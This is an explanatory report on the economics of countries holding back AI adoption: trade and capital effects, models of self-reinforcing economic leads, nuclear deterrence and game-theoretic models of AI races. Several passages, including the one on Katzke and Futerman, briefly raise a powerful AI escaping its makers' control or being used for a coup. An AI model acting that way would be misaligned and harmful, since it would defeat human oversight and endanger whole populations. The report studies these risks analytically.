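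In *The Global Welfare Impact of China*, Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang (2014) tested Samuelson's conjecture in a model with many countries. They compared equal productivity growth in all Chinese industries with faster growth in the industries where China had been weakest. Contrary to the conjecture, the large majority of countries gained more in the second case. This is good evidence that ordinary catch-up by a large trading partner does little harm, but weaker evidence about a partner that pulls ahead of everyone in nearly every industry at once.

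Samuelson thought that countries' attempts to defend themselves would often do more damage than the original loss, so he did not recommend tariffs.

### When the terms of trade turn against labour or resources

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) studies countries that export mainly natural resources or cheap labour. In its basic model, one country exports a resource, and advanced economies combine it with skilled labour to make consumer goods. An innovation then lets skilled workers do some tasks that used to need the resource.

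The innovation raises world output, which increases demand for everything, but it also reduces the share of world income that goes to the exporter's resource. Suppose that share falls from 20 percent to 15 while world output rises by 7 percent. The exporter's income is multiplied by 0.75 × 1.07, or about 0.80, so it falls by about a fifth. World output would have to rise by a third for the exporter to break even.

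Explosive growth would make breaking even much easier. At 18 percent a year, world output rises by a third in less than two years. The exporter would lose income only if its share of world income kept shrinking by about 15 percent a year, which would take it from 20 percent to 4 percent within a decade. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the effects to differ between resources, and note that oil exporters could fare very differently from exporters of rare earth metals.

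They find the same pattern for a country that exports labour through simple manufactures such as textiles. Automation lowers worldwide demand for labour, and the country's income falls in absolute terms unless capital is already very plentiful. If labour earns 60 percent of world income, the harm stops once capital per worker is about 5.3 times the level at which the automation first became worthwhile.

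In the long run, investors respond to automation by building more capital, which raises wages again. In a model with only capital and labour and a fixed long-run return on capital, workers always end up better off. But if land or minerals are also scarce, their owners may take the gains, and they take all of the long-run gains when machines are perfect substitutes for workers. Two countries that held back AI in the same way could therefore fare very differently if only one had a scarce mineral such as copper.

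Korinek and Stiglitz also doubt that AI markets will be competitive. An AI system is expensive to create but costs very little to copy, so a few firms could serve the whole world. Their home countries would become "superstar countries" that collect the profits. A monopolist whose costs fall by half need not halve its prices, so prices in the import example could fall much less than costs do.

### When capital leaves

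Restraining automation can also drive investors abroad. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models an advanced and a developing region with an initial income gap of 15 to 1. Firms in both regions produce with labour, ordinary capital and "robots", which stand for AI and all related technology. The robot share of income in the advanced region starts at 4 percent, and robot productivity then doubles in both regions over four periods.

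If robots are close substitutes for workers (an elasticity of substitution of 3), output in the advanced region eventually rises by about 39 percent. The developing region gains less, because low wages give its firms less reason to use robots. Its output falls at first because savers send their money to the advanced region, where returns are higher, leaving too little investment to maintain the capital stock at home. Wages also fall, and take longer to recover than in the advanced region.

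Savers in the developing region gain by investing in the advanced region. They come to own some of its machines, and the income from those machines eventually lets the developing region consume more than it produces. When Alonso and colleagues ban capital flows in the model, the developing region avoids most of the fall in output but loses almost all of its long-run gain in consumption.

A rich restraining economy would face the same choice with much more money at stake. Suppose it produces 100 a year and owns foreign assets worth 50, which earn 18 percent. If it reinvests everything, after ten years the assets are worth about 262 and earn 47 a year, nearly half of its original output. For a country with large savings, this income would considerably reduce the loss from restraining automation, as long as adopting economies let foreigners own their firms and did not tax the profits away. Workers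 without savings would gain little, and GDP would not include the foreign income because it measures only production at home.

Alonso and colleagues also study a version with two goods and two kinds of workers, where robots replace unskilled workers and complement skilled ones. The advanced region makes more of the unskilled-intensive good, and the good's price falls. Because the developing region specializes in that good, its output can fall permanently. The advanced region's gain also depends on skills in this version. In a one-good model with the same two kinds of workers, that gain is about 23 percent instead of 39 percent.

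They point out that the price would move the other way if robots replaced skilled workers instead. That matters for AI, which so far does office and professional work much better than physical work. While that lasts, a poor country's garment exports could buy more imports, and the terms of trade could worsen for a rich economy that restrains automation and exports legal, financial or engineering services.

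### What would still sell

Automated economies would still need minerals and energy to build and run their machines. Owners of natural resources receive less than 5 percent of world income today. If they received 5 percent after world output had grown tenfold, they would earn half as much as the entire world economy produces now.

High prices would also attract competitors. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight over the same period, and that the Earth's crust contains rare earth metals throughout, in low concentrations. With enough cheap energy, an adopting economy could extract many of its own minerals. Land is harder to replace, and a non-adopting country can rent it out for data centres and solar farms or earn money from it through tourism.

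Some goods and services would sell because people provide them. Trammell and Korinek cite a list by Korinek that includes childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI. They compare human work to horses and sailboats, which have lost most of their practical uses but which people still spend substantial sums on. They conclude that economic theory cannot predict how much such services will cost relative to other things. Few of these services are easy to export. A childminder, for example, has to be where the child is. A non-adopting economy might have some advantage in handmade goods, because buyers could more easily believe that no machine had made them.

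Latham-Proença, who estimated the ten-year adoption lag, considers these opportunities real but limited. In a post on the blog ChatGDP, he expects demand to rise for minerals, energy and tourism, but thinks exploiting it would take clever economic strategy. If machines automate physical production, manufacturing becomes more competitive in the adopting economies, and he sees no reason why Ethiopia's garment industry would do better than it does now. He concedes that this conclusion changes if robots remain poor at physical work, because countries with many young workers could then specialize in exporting physical goods.

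The opposing argument is that growth at home hardly matters if people in a poor country can import extremely cheap electric cars and pills that cure every disease. Latham-Proença replies that people with low incomes could still afford little of what the automated economies make. He adds that even if everyone gains enormously, poorer countries would gain much more by adopting faster.

His first reply is weaker for medicines than for cars. People almost everywhere could afford a pill that costs a few cents to make if it sold for close to that, though patents or monopolies could keep the price too high. The second reply is about how much more a country could have had, so even if it is right, the country might still gain a great deal from imports alone. In Jones's calculations, people who are already rich value longer lives far more than extra consumption. A rich country that held back AI but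 imported the medicines could therefore get much of the benefit that matters most to its citizens.

### Buying AI-made goods and buying AI services

A non-adopting economy could import goods made with AI but forbid its firms to use foreign AI services. Its people would get cheaper cars and medicines, and the ban would be fairly easy to combine with ordinary trade. But its hospitals, schools and builders, which benefit least from imports, would work much as before.

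AI services may also be the import whose price falls fastest. Suppose a country spends 25 percent of its income on imported goods that get 10 percent cheaper each year, and 5 percent on AI services that get 50 percent cheaper. The goods add 2.6 percentage points to annual growth and the services add 3.5, so banning the services would lose the country more than half of the gain. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI prices have recently fallen much faster than 50 percent a year.

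If the country allows unlimited imports of AI services, it barely restrains automation. A firm that rents AI workers from a foreign data centre automates its work as thoroughly as if the data centre were next door. The country mainly gives up the profits from developing AI. To automate physical work, it would also have to allow robots.

At the other extreme, a country could ban both the services and everything made with their help. It would give up nearly all the gains from trade with automated economies. It would also struggle to enforce the ban, because customs officers cannot tell from inspecting a car whether an AI system designed its brakes.

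The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* projects that, if AI's effects are moderate, AI could make world trade 34 to 37 percent larger by 2040 than it would otherwise be. Trade in services that firms can deliver online, including AI services, would grow the most, by 42 percent. *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth* (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025) attributes the overall increase to lower trade costs, growing sales of AI services across borders, and large productivity gains in industries that trade a lot.

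If lower-income economies do not catch up in digital infrastructure and technology, their incomes rise by 8 percent by 2040, compared with 14 percent in high-income economies. If they close half of the infrastructure gap and adopt AI more widely, they gain 15 percent. Nearly half of that gain depends on using more AI themselves. Even the economies that fail to catch up use some AI in these scenarios, so a country that banned it would probably gain less than 8 percent from trade alone.

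These effects are much smaller than those full automation would have. The background study *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025) estimates that world GDP would rise by 13.2 percent over 15 years in its most favourable scenario, or about 0.8 percentage points a year. Returns shift towards capital, but workers gain too, and the extra pay that skilled workers earn shrinks. On these figures, a country that failed to catch up would fall only about 5 percent further behind the high-income economies by 2040.

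## When an economic lead becomes irreversible

Trade can make a country that restrains automation richer even as it falls further behind the leader, and the country could still adopt AI later. The leader's advantage becomes irreversible once no policy open to that country would let it catch up. That could happen if being ahead made the leader grow even faster, or if the leader used its wealth to take something that followers could never get back.

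### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. People usually imagine a country gaining one by military means. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson considers whether a country could gain one through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone.

The argument starts from accelerating growth, under which larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. If two economies are on the same accelerating path and one is 50 percent larger, the smaller one is about 14 years behind at today's growth rate of 3 percent. That lag stays the same, but once output on the path doubles every two years, 14 years amounts to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

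Countries that trade freely share machines, materials and ideas, so they accelerate together as if they were one large economy. If the United States, with a quarter of world output, stopped trading with everyone else, the rest of the world would form a larger bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to leave the rest behind.

Davidson thinks a leader in AI could plausibly get that far by repeating Britain's eightfold rise during the Industrial Revolution. A comparable rise would take China from about a fifth of world output to two thirds, and the United States slightly higher. The comparison is weak because Britain's share took four centuries to grow from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, and never came close to half.

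A bloc would need a smaller increase in its share of world output than a single country would. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent of world output, though this bloc would lose its majority if Australia alone left.

The half-of-output threshold also assumes that everyone else is automating. If economies with 55 percent of world output held back, an automating economy with 25 percent would already be larger than its automating rivals combined, which would have only 20 percent. Widespread restraint would therefore make it easier for one country to outgrow the rest of the world.

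No country makes everything it needs, however. Advanced chips depend on specialized firms in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, whose machines the United States could not quickly replace. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Shares of world output would stay the same, so a leader with more than half could still outgrow the others. Davidson considers the drop in output a small loss if output doubles every year or even every week. At 30 percent annual growth, though, the leader would need more than four years to regain its previous output, and few governments would survive that. A gradual separation would reduce output less, and a leader might use the threat of one to obtain trade terms that preserved its lead.

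A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would also set a precedent for some of its members to outgrow the others. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members might foresee this and refuse to start. Davidson doubts this worry would stop a single country, whose government can prevent its regions from breaking away, or a bloc united by a strong ideology.

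Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. Davidson is unsure whether any country would make that effort or succeed.

A leader could still make a temporary lead permanent by claiming solar energy in space, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. A country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim 90 percent of that energy if arriving first gave it a large enough advantage, but Davidson leaves open how large that advantage would be.

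### A model of leads that feed on themselves

Davidson's argument has one feedback loop, in which higher output leads to faster growth, while Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models several. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance within a strategically relevant period.

The model has a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

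- technology, meaning how good each side's AI is
- deployment, meaning how widely each side uses AI in production
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and power available to run it
- other capital, such as factories and buildings.

Better technology leads to wider deployment, which produces data and experience that improve the technology further. Both raise income, and the leader spends part of its extra income on hardware, which allows still more deployment. But followers also copy technology, markets become saturated, and rivals build their own data centres, all of which counteract this feedback.

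Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and with simpler letters than Sytsma uses, the core of the model is:

change in technology gap = *s* × technology gap + *b* × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = *c* × technology gap − *d* × deployment gap

change in hardware gap = *m* × income gap − *h* × hardware gap

All gaps are in logarithms, so 0.1 is a lead of about 10 percent and 0.69 is a twofold lead. A further term limits deployment if the leader tries to deploy more AI than its hardware can run.

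The number *s* matters most. If it is negative, copying is enough to close the technology gap; at −0.14, the gap halves every five years. If *s* is positive, a better AI system helps its owner improve AI faster than followers can copy, so the gap widens by itself. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, even when *s* is only slightly above zero.

### When the gap closes and when it widens

If hardware is plentiful, the gap closes only if *s* is negative and |*s*| × *d* is greater than *b* × *c*, meaning that copying and saturation together outweigh the feedback loop between deployment and technology.

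Suppose copying and saturation each remove a fifth of a gap per year, so *s* is −0.2 and *d* is 0.2. Their product is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, the loop's strength is only 0.01 and the leader's advantage fades. If both are 0.3, it is 0.09 and the advantage grows. Starting with a lead of about 10 percent in both technology and deployment, and letting other capital adjust at once, the income gap develops as follows:

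| Strength of *b* and *c* | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 56 |

Neither row includes an intelligence explosion. In the second row, the logarithm of the gap grows by about 10 percent a year, so the growth premium also rises, from 2 percentage points at the start to 40 after thirty years.

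A shortage of hardware slows deployment, but it can also protect the leader. The gap then closes only if:

size of *s* × (*h* − *m*) > *b* × *m*

With *s* at −0.2, *h* at 0.2 and *m* at 0.05, the leader pulls away if *b* is above 0.6. If the leader reinvests less and *m* falls to 0.01, *b* must exceed 3.8, far above any value Sytsma considers. A rich country could therefore keep its lead through spending alone if it put about 5 percent of its output into AI infrastructure, but not if it put in only 1 percent.

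Capital other than hardware mainly affects how fast the income gap opens. Sytsma runs the model with investment responding to higher productivity either immediately or gradually. Gradual investment delays the income gap, but when hardware is plentiful it cannot make a widening technology gap close.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of 3 to 24 months. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome after 20 years.

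| Head start | Investment | Gap closing | Gap widening, below 100-fold | 100-fold gap reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| 3 months | Slow | 24 | 38 | 39 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20 | 27 | 53 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22 | 33 | 45 |
| 12 months | Fast | 21 | 23 | 57 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| 24 months | Fast | 22 | 16 | 62 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20 | 21 | 58 |

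For a gap to reach 100-fold after 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the runs where the gap was widening but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only 30 percent richer after 20 years. A government in one of those runs would have had trouble telling from statistics whether the gap would keep widening or was about to close.

The length of the head start hardly changes how often the gap closes, because in this model that depends on the feedback loops. When the gap widens, a longer head start makes it larger by year 20. If a short pause simply gives a rival a longer head start, the model implies that the pause would do little lasting harm where copying is strong, but considerable harm where it is weak.

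Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent had self-reinforcing technology. Reinvestment in hardware was the main cause in 80 others. The loop between deployment and technology was the main cause in only 2, since fast deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage. In Sytsma's shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology took only three years.

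### Why these percentages are not probabilities

How often a decisive advantage appears in the table depends on the assumed range of *s*, so the table isn't evidence that such an advantage is about as likely as not. Sytsma drew *s* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five eighths of that range is above zero. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore had self-reinforcing technology by assumption, and in this model the gap always widens in such runs.

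By the published counts, roughly 78 percent of the runs with self-reinforcing technology reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a 10 percent chance but accepted the rest of the model would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 percent instead of 51. At a 25 percent chance, the figure would be about 24 percent.

The top of the range comes from a rough calculation. Software progress in AI has recently had the same effect as doubling computing power every six months, or about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast for the leader, which adds three times the current rate. He also supposes that half of the improvement matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of that remains after others copy it. This gives 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about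 0.5. The figure of one half rests on studies of past AI progress, while the quarter is an assumption.

The way the model uses the result is also a problem. The calculation produces a constant growth premium of about 50 percentage points a year, but the model multiplies 0.5 by the size of the gap, so the premium rises as the gap grows. The two premiums are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. With *s* at 0.5 and no other feedback, a 10 percent lead in technology becomes a 1.4-million-fold lead in ten years, and after twenty years the ratio has more than 900 digits. Sytsma acknowledges that if copying became easier as the gap grew, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

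Real evidence about *s* is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates suggested that AI progress was not yet sustaining itself but might soon. Even self-sustaining progress would not determine whether *s* is positive or negative, because *s* also depends on how quickly followers copy the leader.

Sytsma lists further limits. The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, and an appendix shows that the feedback through deployment is weaker while people remain important in production. The model has a single product and leaves out alliances, political responses and explicit trade in goods and services. It also assumes that AI works reliably and stays under control, so the leader never has an accident. If a country holds back because it doubts that assumption, the model covers what it could lose by waiting but not the accidents it could avoid.

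### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's research and data-centre construction. Another, "ecosystem containment", limits the leader's sales in other countries through technical standards, purchasing rules and restrictions on access to platforms.

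| Policy | Strength | 100-fold gap averted, self-reinforcing technology | 100-fold gap averted, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When technology reinforces itself, even strong denial usually only delays a 100-fold gap, by an average of about 1.3 years in the runs where the gap still arrives. Sytsma found that acting early helps, with strong denial preventing about a quarter of these gaps if it starts while the gap is still small.

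The low success rates depend heavily on how powerful Sytsma assumed the policies to be. Strong denial lowers *s* by 0.06, which can make it negative only if it was already below 0.06. Values that low make up 12 percent of the positive range, close to the 11.5 percent of cases averted. The weaker versions lower *s* by 0.04 and 0.02, or 8 and 4 percent of the range, and avert 6.2 and 3.0 percent of cases. A policy that cut *s* by 0.3 would avert many more cases in the model, although nobody has shown that such a policy exists. The high success rates in the other runs come from only about 80 simulations.

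All of these policies slow the leader rather than speed up the follower. To use them, an economy that restrained automation would have to control something the leader needed. The Netherlands has ASML, but most countries have nothing comparable, and a country that had withdrawn from advanced AI would probably have less such influence every year.

### From output to power

If a leader 100 times as rich as its rival spent 10 percent of its output on hardware, one year's spending would equal ten years of the rival's output. But Sytsma does not claim that such a leader could force others to obey it, and accepts that even a self-reinforcing lead might not be permanent.

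The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that total output is a poor measure of a country's power, because a country first has to feed its people, keep order and replace what production uses up. Only what remains, its net resources, is available for competing with other states.

Suppose a country has 100 people who each produce 6 units of goods and need 5 to live on. Its total output is 600, but it has only 100 to spare. Another country has 20 people who each produce 15 units and also need 5. Its total output is only 300, but it has 200 to spare. Nobody measures these net resources directly over long periods, so Beckley approximates them by multiplying total output by output per head. He finds that this measure predicts the winners of past wars and disputes better than total output does.

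Qing China, which ruled until 1912, is a famous example. Britain defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839–42, took Hong Kong and forced five ports open to trade. Interpolating between the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for 1820 and 1870 gives China about four times Britain's output in 1840, but only about a quarter of its income per head. On Beckley's measure, the two countries were roughly equal.

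Net resources therefore explain why China's size gave it so little advantage, but not why it lost so heavily. Britain also had steam-powered warships and better guns, and could choose where to attack. By 1870 Britain was ahead by about three to one on Beckley's measure, even though China's economy was still almost twice as large. A populous restraining economy could likewise lose the protection of its size well before its rival overtook it in total output.

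Beckley's formula probably exaggerates the effect of a gap between two rich countries, though. If two countries have equal populations and one has ten times the income, the formula makes it 100 times as powerful. But suppose incomes are $50,000 and $500,000 per person, and basic needs cost $15,000 per person in both countries. The richer country then has $485,000 per person left over and the poorer one has $35,000, a ratio of about 14.

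A fast-growing economy also has to reinvest much of what it produces. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of 18 percent growth, investment takes 56 percent of output. An adopting economy with an output of 200 would have 88 left for consumption and weapons, while a restraining economy with an output of 100 that invests a quarter of it would have 75. The adopter produces twice as much but has only 17 percent more for consumption and weapons, unless it invests less and grows more slowly. This small gap protects the restraining economy for a few years at most, because the adopter's 88 grows by 18 percent a year.

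Even a large surplus does not guarantee victory. The United States had far greater net resources than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but eventually withdrew from both, partly because the outcome mattered less to Americans than to the people fighting them.

### Nuclear weapons and the security of poorer states

The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and perhaps a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either country because both have nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal can deter a rival with a larger or more expensive one if enough of it would survive an attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return, an ability called a secure second strike.

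Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence limits what even a technologically far superior state can impose on its opponents. As Rodriguez, who interviewed them, summarizes their argument, AI would affect security most by undermining this deterrence, rather than by enriching one side or strengthening its conventional forces.

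A surprise attack would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose a restraining state has 100 nuclear missiles, each with the same independent chance of surviving it.

| Chance that the attacker destroys each missile | Expected survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 99.4% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Most leaders would not risk losing a major city for a 37 percent chance of complete success. But the table also shows how quickly protection could disappear, since raising the chance of stopping each weapon from 99 to 99.9 percent would greatly increase the chance of complete success. These chances would not be independent, because one discovery, such as a way to track submarines or disable a command network, could expose many weapons at once.

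*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI might make such a disarming attack possible for the first time since the late 1950s. Lawfare describes a scenario in which one country uses AI to disable another's arsenal and can then threaten a nuclear strike without fear of retaliation. Lawfare therefore considers the effect on deterrence more important than who develops the technology first.

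The risk depends on the gap in capability between rivals. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank analysis of superintelligence, observes that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. A country that holds back on automation might therefore limit AI in its civilian economy but keep using it to protect its weapons and detect attacks. That would cost much less than matching a rival's whole economy. However, military systems also depend on civilian chips and engineers, and exempting the military could weaken the safety case for holding back.

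In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making a country's AI industry resilient enough to withstand disruption, much as the Cold War superpowers made their nuclear forces able to survive an attack. They consider it dangerous in itself for countries to expect that the first to develop advanced AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that expectation drives an all-out race.

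Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so most restraining economies would have to rely on an ally's. If that ally is an adopting economy, it could ask for a lot in return. Nuclear weapons also protect a country's survival far better than its prosperity. A government can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation against an invasion, but hardly against a rival that refuses to sell it AI services, outbids it for copper or builds solar panels in space.

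## How the size of the premium changes the incentives to hold back

A government's losses from holding back AI depend partly on what its rivals, who face the same choice, do. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, can show when rivals would hold back together. In the simplest game, a larger growth premium makes it harder for them to cooperate in this way. Some researchers conclude the opposite, mainly because they expect AI's dangers to grow along with its rewards.

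### A game between two states

Each of two states either restrains or adopts advanced AI. Adopting brings its owner a gain *v*, but it also exposes both states to accidents, at an expected loss of *c* each. If both adopt, each therefore loses 2*c*. A state that restrains alone also loses *d* by falling behind. Mutual restraint is worth 0. One state's payoffs are:

| | Rival restrains | Rival adopts |
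|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0 | −c − d |
| Adopt | v − c | v − 2c |

If its rival holds back, a state does better by adopting when *v* > *c*. If its rival adopts, the state does better by adopting when *v* − 2*c* > −*c* − *d*, which simplifies to *v* + *d* > *c*. Both states prefer mutual adoption to mutual restraint when *v* > 2*c*.

With *c* at 10 and *d* at 4, a lone restrainer gets −14, and the rest depends on *v*:

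| v | Adopting alone | Both adopt | What each state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −15 | Restrains whatever the rival does |
| 8 | −2 | −12 | Restrains only if the rival does |
| 14 | 4 | −6 | Adopts whatever the rival does, though both would prefer mutual restraint |
| 25 | 15 | 5 | Adopts, and both prefer mutual adoption |

The behaviour changes when *v* passes 6, 10 and 20.

When the premium is 8, the game is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma or coordination game. Each state prefers to hold back if its rival does, but may adopt automation if it doubts that the rival will hold back. Once both have adopted, neither gains by stopping alone. When the premium is 14, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by adopting whether or not the other does, so both adopt and end up with −6 each, when they could have had 0 each by holding back.

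The loss from falling behind, *d*, has no effect on whether a state would cheat on a rival that restrains. It does affect how much the states have to trust each other. In the stag hunt, a state should restrain only if the chance that its rival will restrain is at least:

(v + d − c) / d

When *d* is 4, a state must be 50 percent sure that the other side will hold back if *v* is 8, and 75 percent sure if *v* is 9. If *d* were 40, a state with a *v* of 8 would have to be 95 percent sure. Fear of falling behind can therefore make an agreement fail even when neither side wants to break it.

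How far a larger growth premium raises *v* depends on what a government values. Suppose *v* is 5 when adoption brings 3 extra points of growth for ten years. If the value of income is logarithmic, a 16-point premium is worth about 27, enough to take the states from restraint all the way to mutual adoption. If utility instead has the ceiling that Jones uses, 16 points are worth about 15 and even infinite income only 19, so the states stay in the prisoner's dilemma. A government that mostly wants power over its rivals may recognize no such ceiling. (These figures hold *c* and *d* constant and ignore growth without AI.)

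### When states choose again and again

States can reconsider every year, which gives them a way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Each can promise to restrain as long as the other does and to adopt forever if the other cheats, a strategy called a grim trigger. A cheater gains v − c in the first round and then loses 2c − v in every later one. The threat works if the states care enough about the future:

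discount factor ≥ (v − c) / c

The discount factor is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. For both sides to keep holding back, it has to be at least 0.2 when *v* is 12, 0.4 when it is 14 and 0.8 when it is 18. A larger premium raises the reward for cheating and also weakens the punishment, because mutual adoption hurts less as *v* rises and no longer works as a punishment when *v* reaches 20.

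A round lasts as long as it takes to discover cheating and respond. With a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the discount factor is about 0.95 if that takes one year and 0.61 if it takes ten. States with a *v* of 18 could therefore sustain restraint if they discovered and responded to cheating within a year, but not if doing so took a decade.

An irreversible lead weakens the threat further, because a cheater that gets far enough ahead may be able to stop its rival from ever adopting. If cheating has a chance *s* of producing such a lead in the first round, the condition becomes:

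discount factor ≥ (v − c) / ((1 − s) × c)

When *v* is 14, a 50 percent chance of an irreversible lead doubles the discount factor required for holding back, from 0.4 to 0.8. If the chance is above 60 percent, no amount of patience is enough to make holding back worthwhile.

### The case that the race is a dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind in AI might stay behind for good, so any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable. The commentator Hunter Ash added that a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but according to those who fear AI most, building it is the same as using it. A state that lost the race would have no way to retaliate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, quotes and disputes both arguments.

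*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a state that pauses for safety while its rival continues always becomes less secure, so both race. But the formula leaves out accidents, and a state that cares only about its capability relative to its rival's has no reason to stop, however dangerous the technology is.

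The best-known early model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), includes disasters. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can cut safety precautions to go faster. More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Less obviously, teams can also behave more dangerously when they know more about one another.

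### The case that rivals share an interest in stopping

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes a race to build it self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. An AI able to defeat a superpower's army would threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Whoever controlled such an AI could overthrow their own government. They conclude that informed, rational states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to.

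Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a state that races alone while the other gets 0. (Their printed table only fits their argument if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11 percent chance that the other will too. The numbers are invented, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work without being perfect.

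In the other, less reassuring example, the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore builds. Inspections would change that decision if they lowered the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent.

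*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calculates how dangerous AI has to be for the race to become a stag hunt. If winning is worth *W* and losing control of AI costs *D*, a state has no reason to race against a rival that pauses once the chance of losing control exceeds:

W / (W + D)

The threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad. As in the two-state game, the harm from losing the race does not affect the threshold. Ash's worry about being defenceless is therefore a reason to demand better proof that the other side has stopped, but it does not by itself make cheating attractive.

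A commenter on the post objected that leaders who expect AI to greatly extend their lives might value victory far more than this suggests. The post's author thought few government leaders take life extension into account, but acknowledged that the heads of AI companies might.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racing makes a rival more likely to race and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than its advocates suppose. James Fearon supports the second point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where he argues that even a state with a huge economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, *d* would be smaller and states would need less trust to hold back.

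Some industry leaders describe their own position as a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if all his competitors joined, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer this too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report the exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. Their answers are weak evidence, since someone who planned to cheat would also have reason to say the same thing.

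### Why the models disagree

A RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, contains a condition that covers both views. Two countries develop AGI, either at a baseline pace or at a faster and riskier one. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still wins with probability *x*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

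(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If the left side is smaller than *c*, the expected cost of acceleration, the race is a stag hunt. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the slower country wins one time in five. The left side is then 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the countries are in a dilemma if *c* is below 24.

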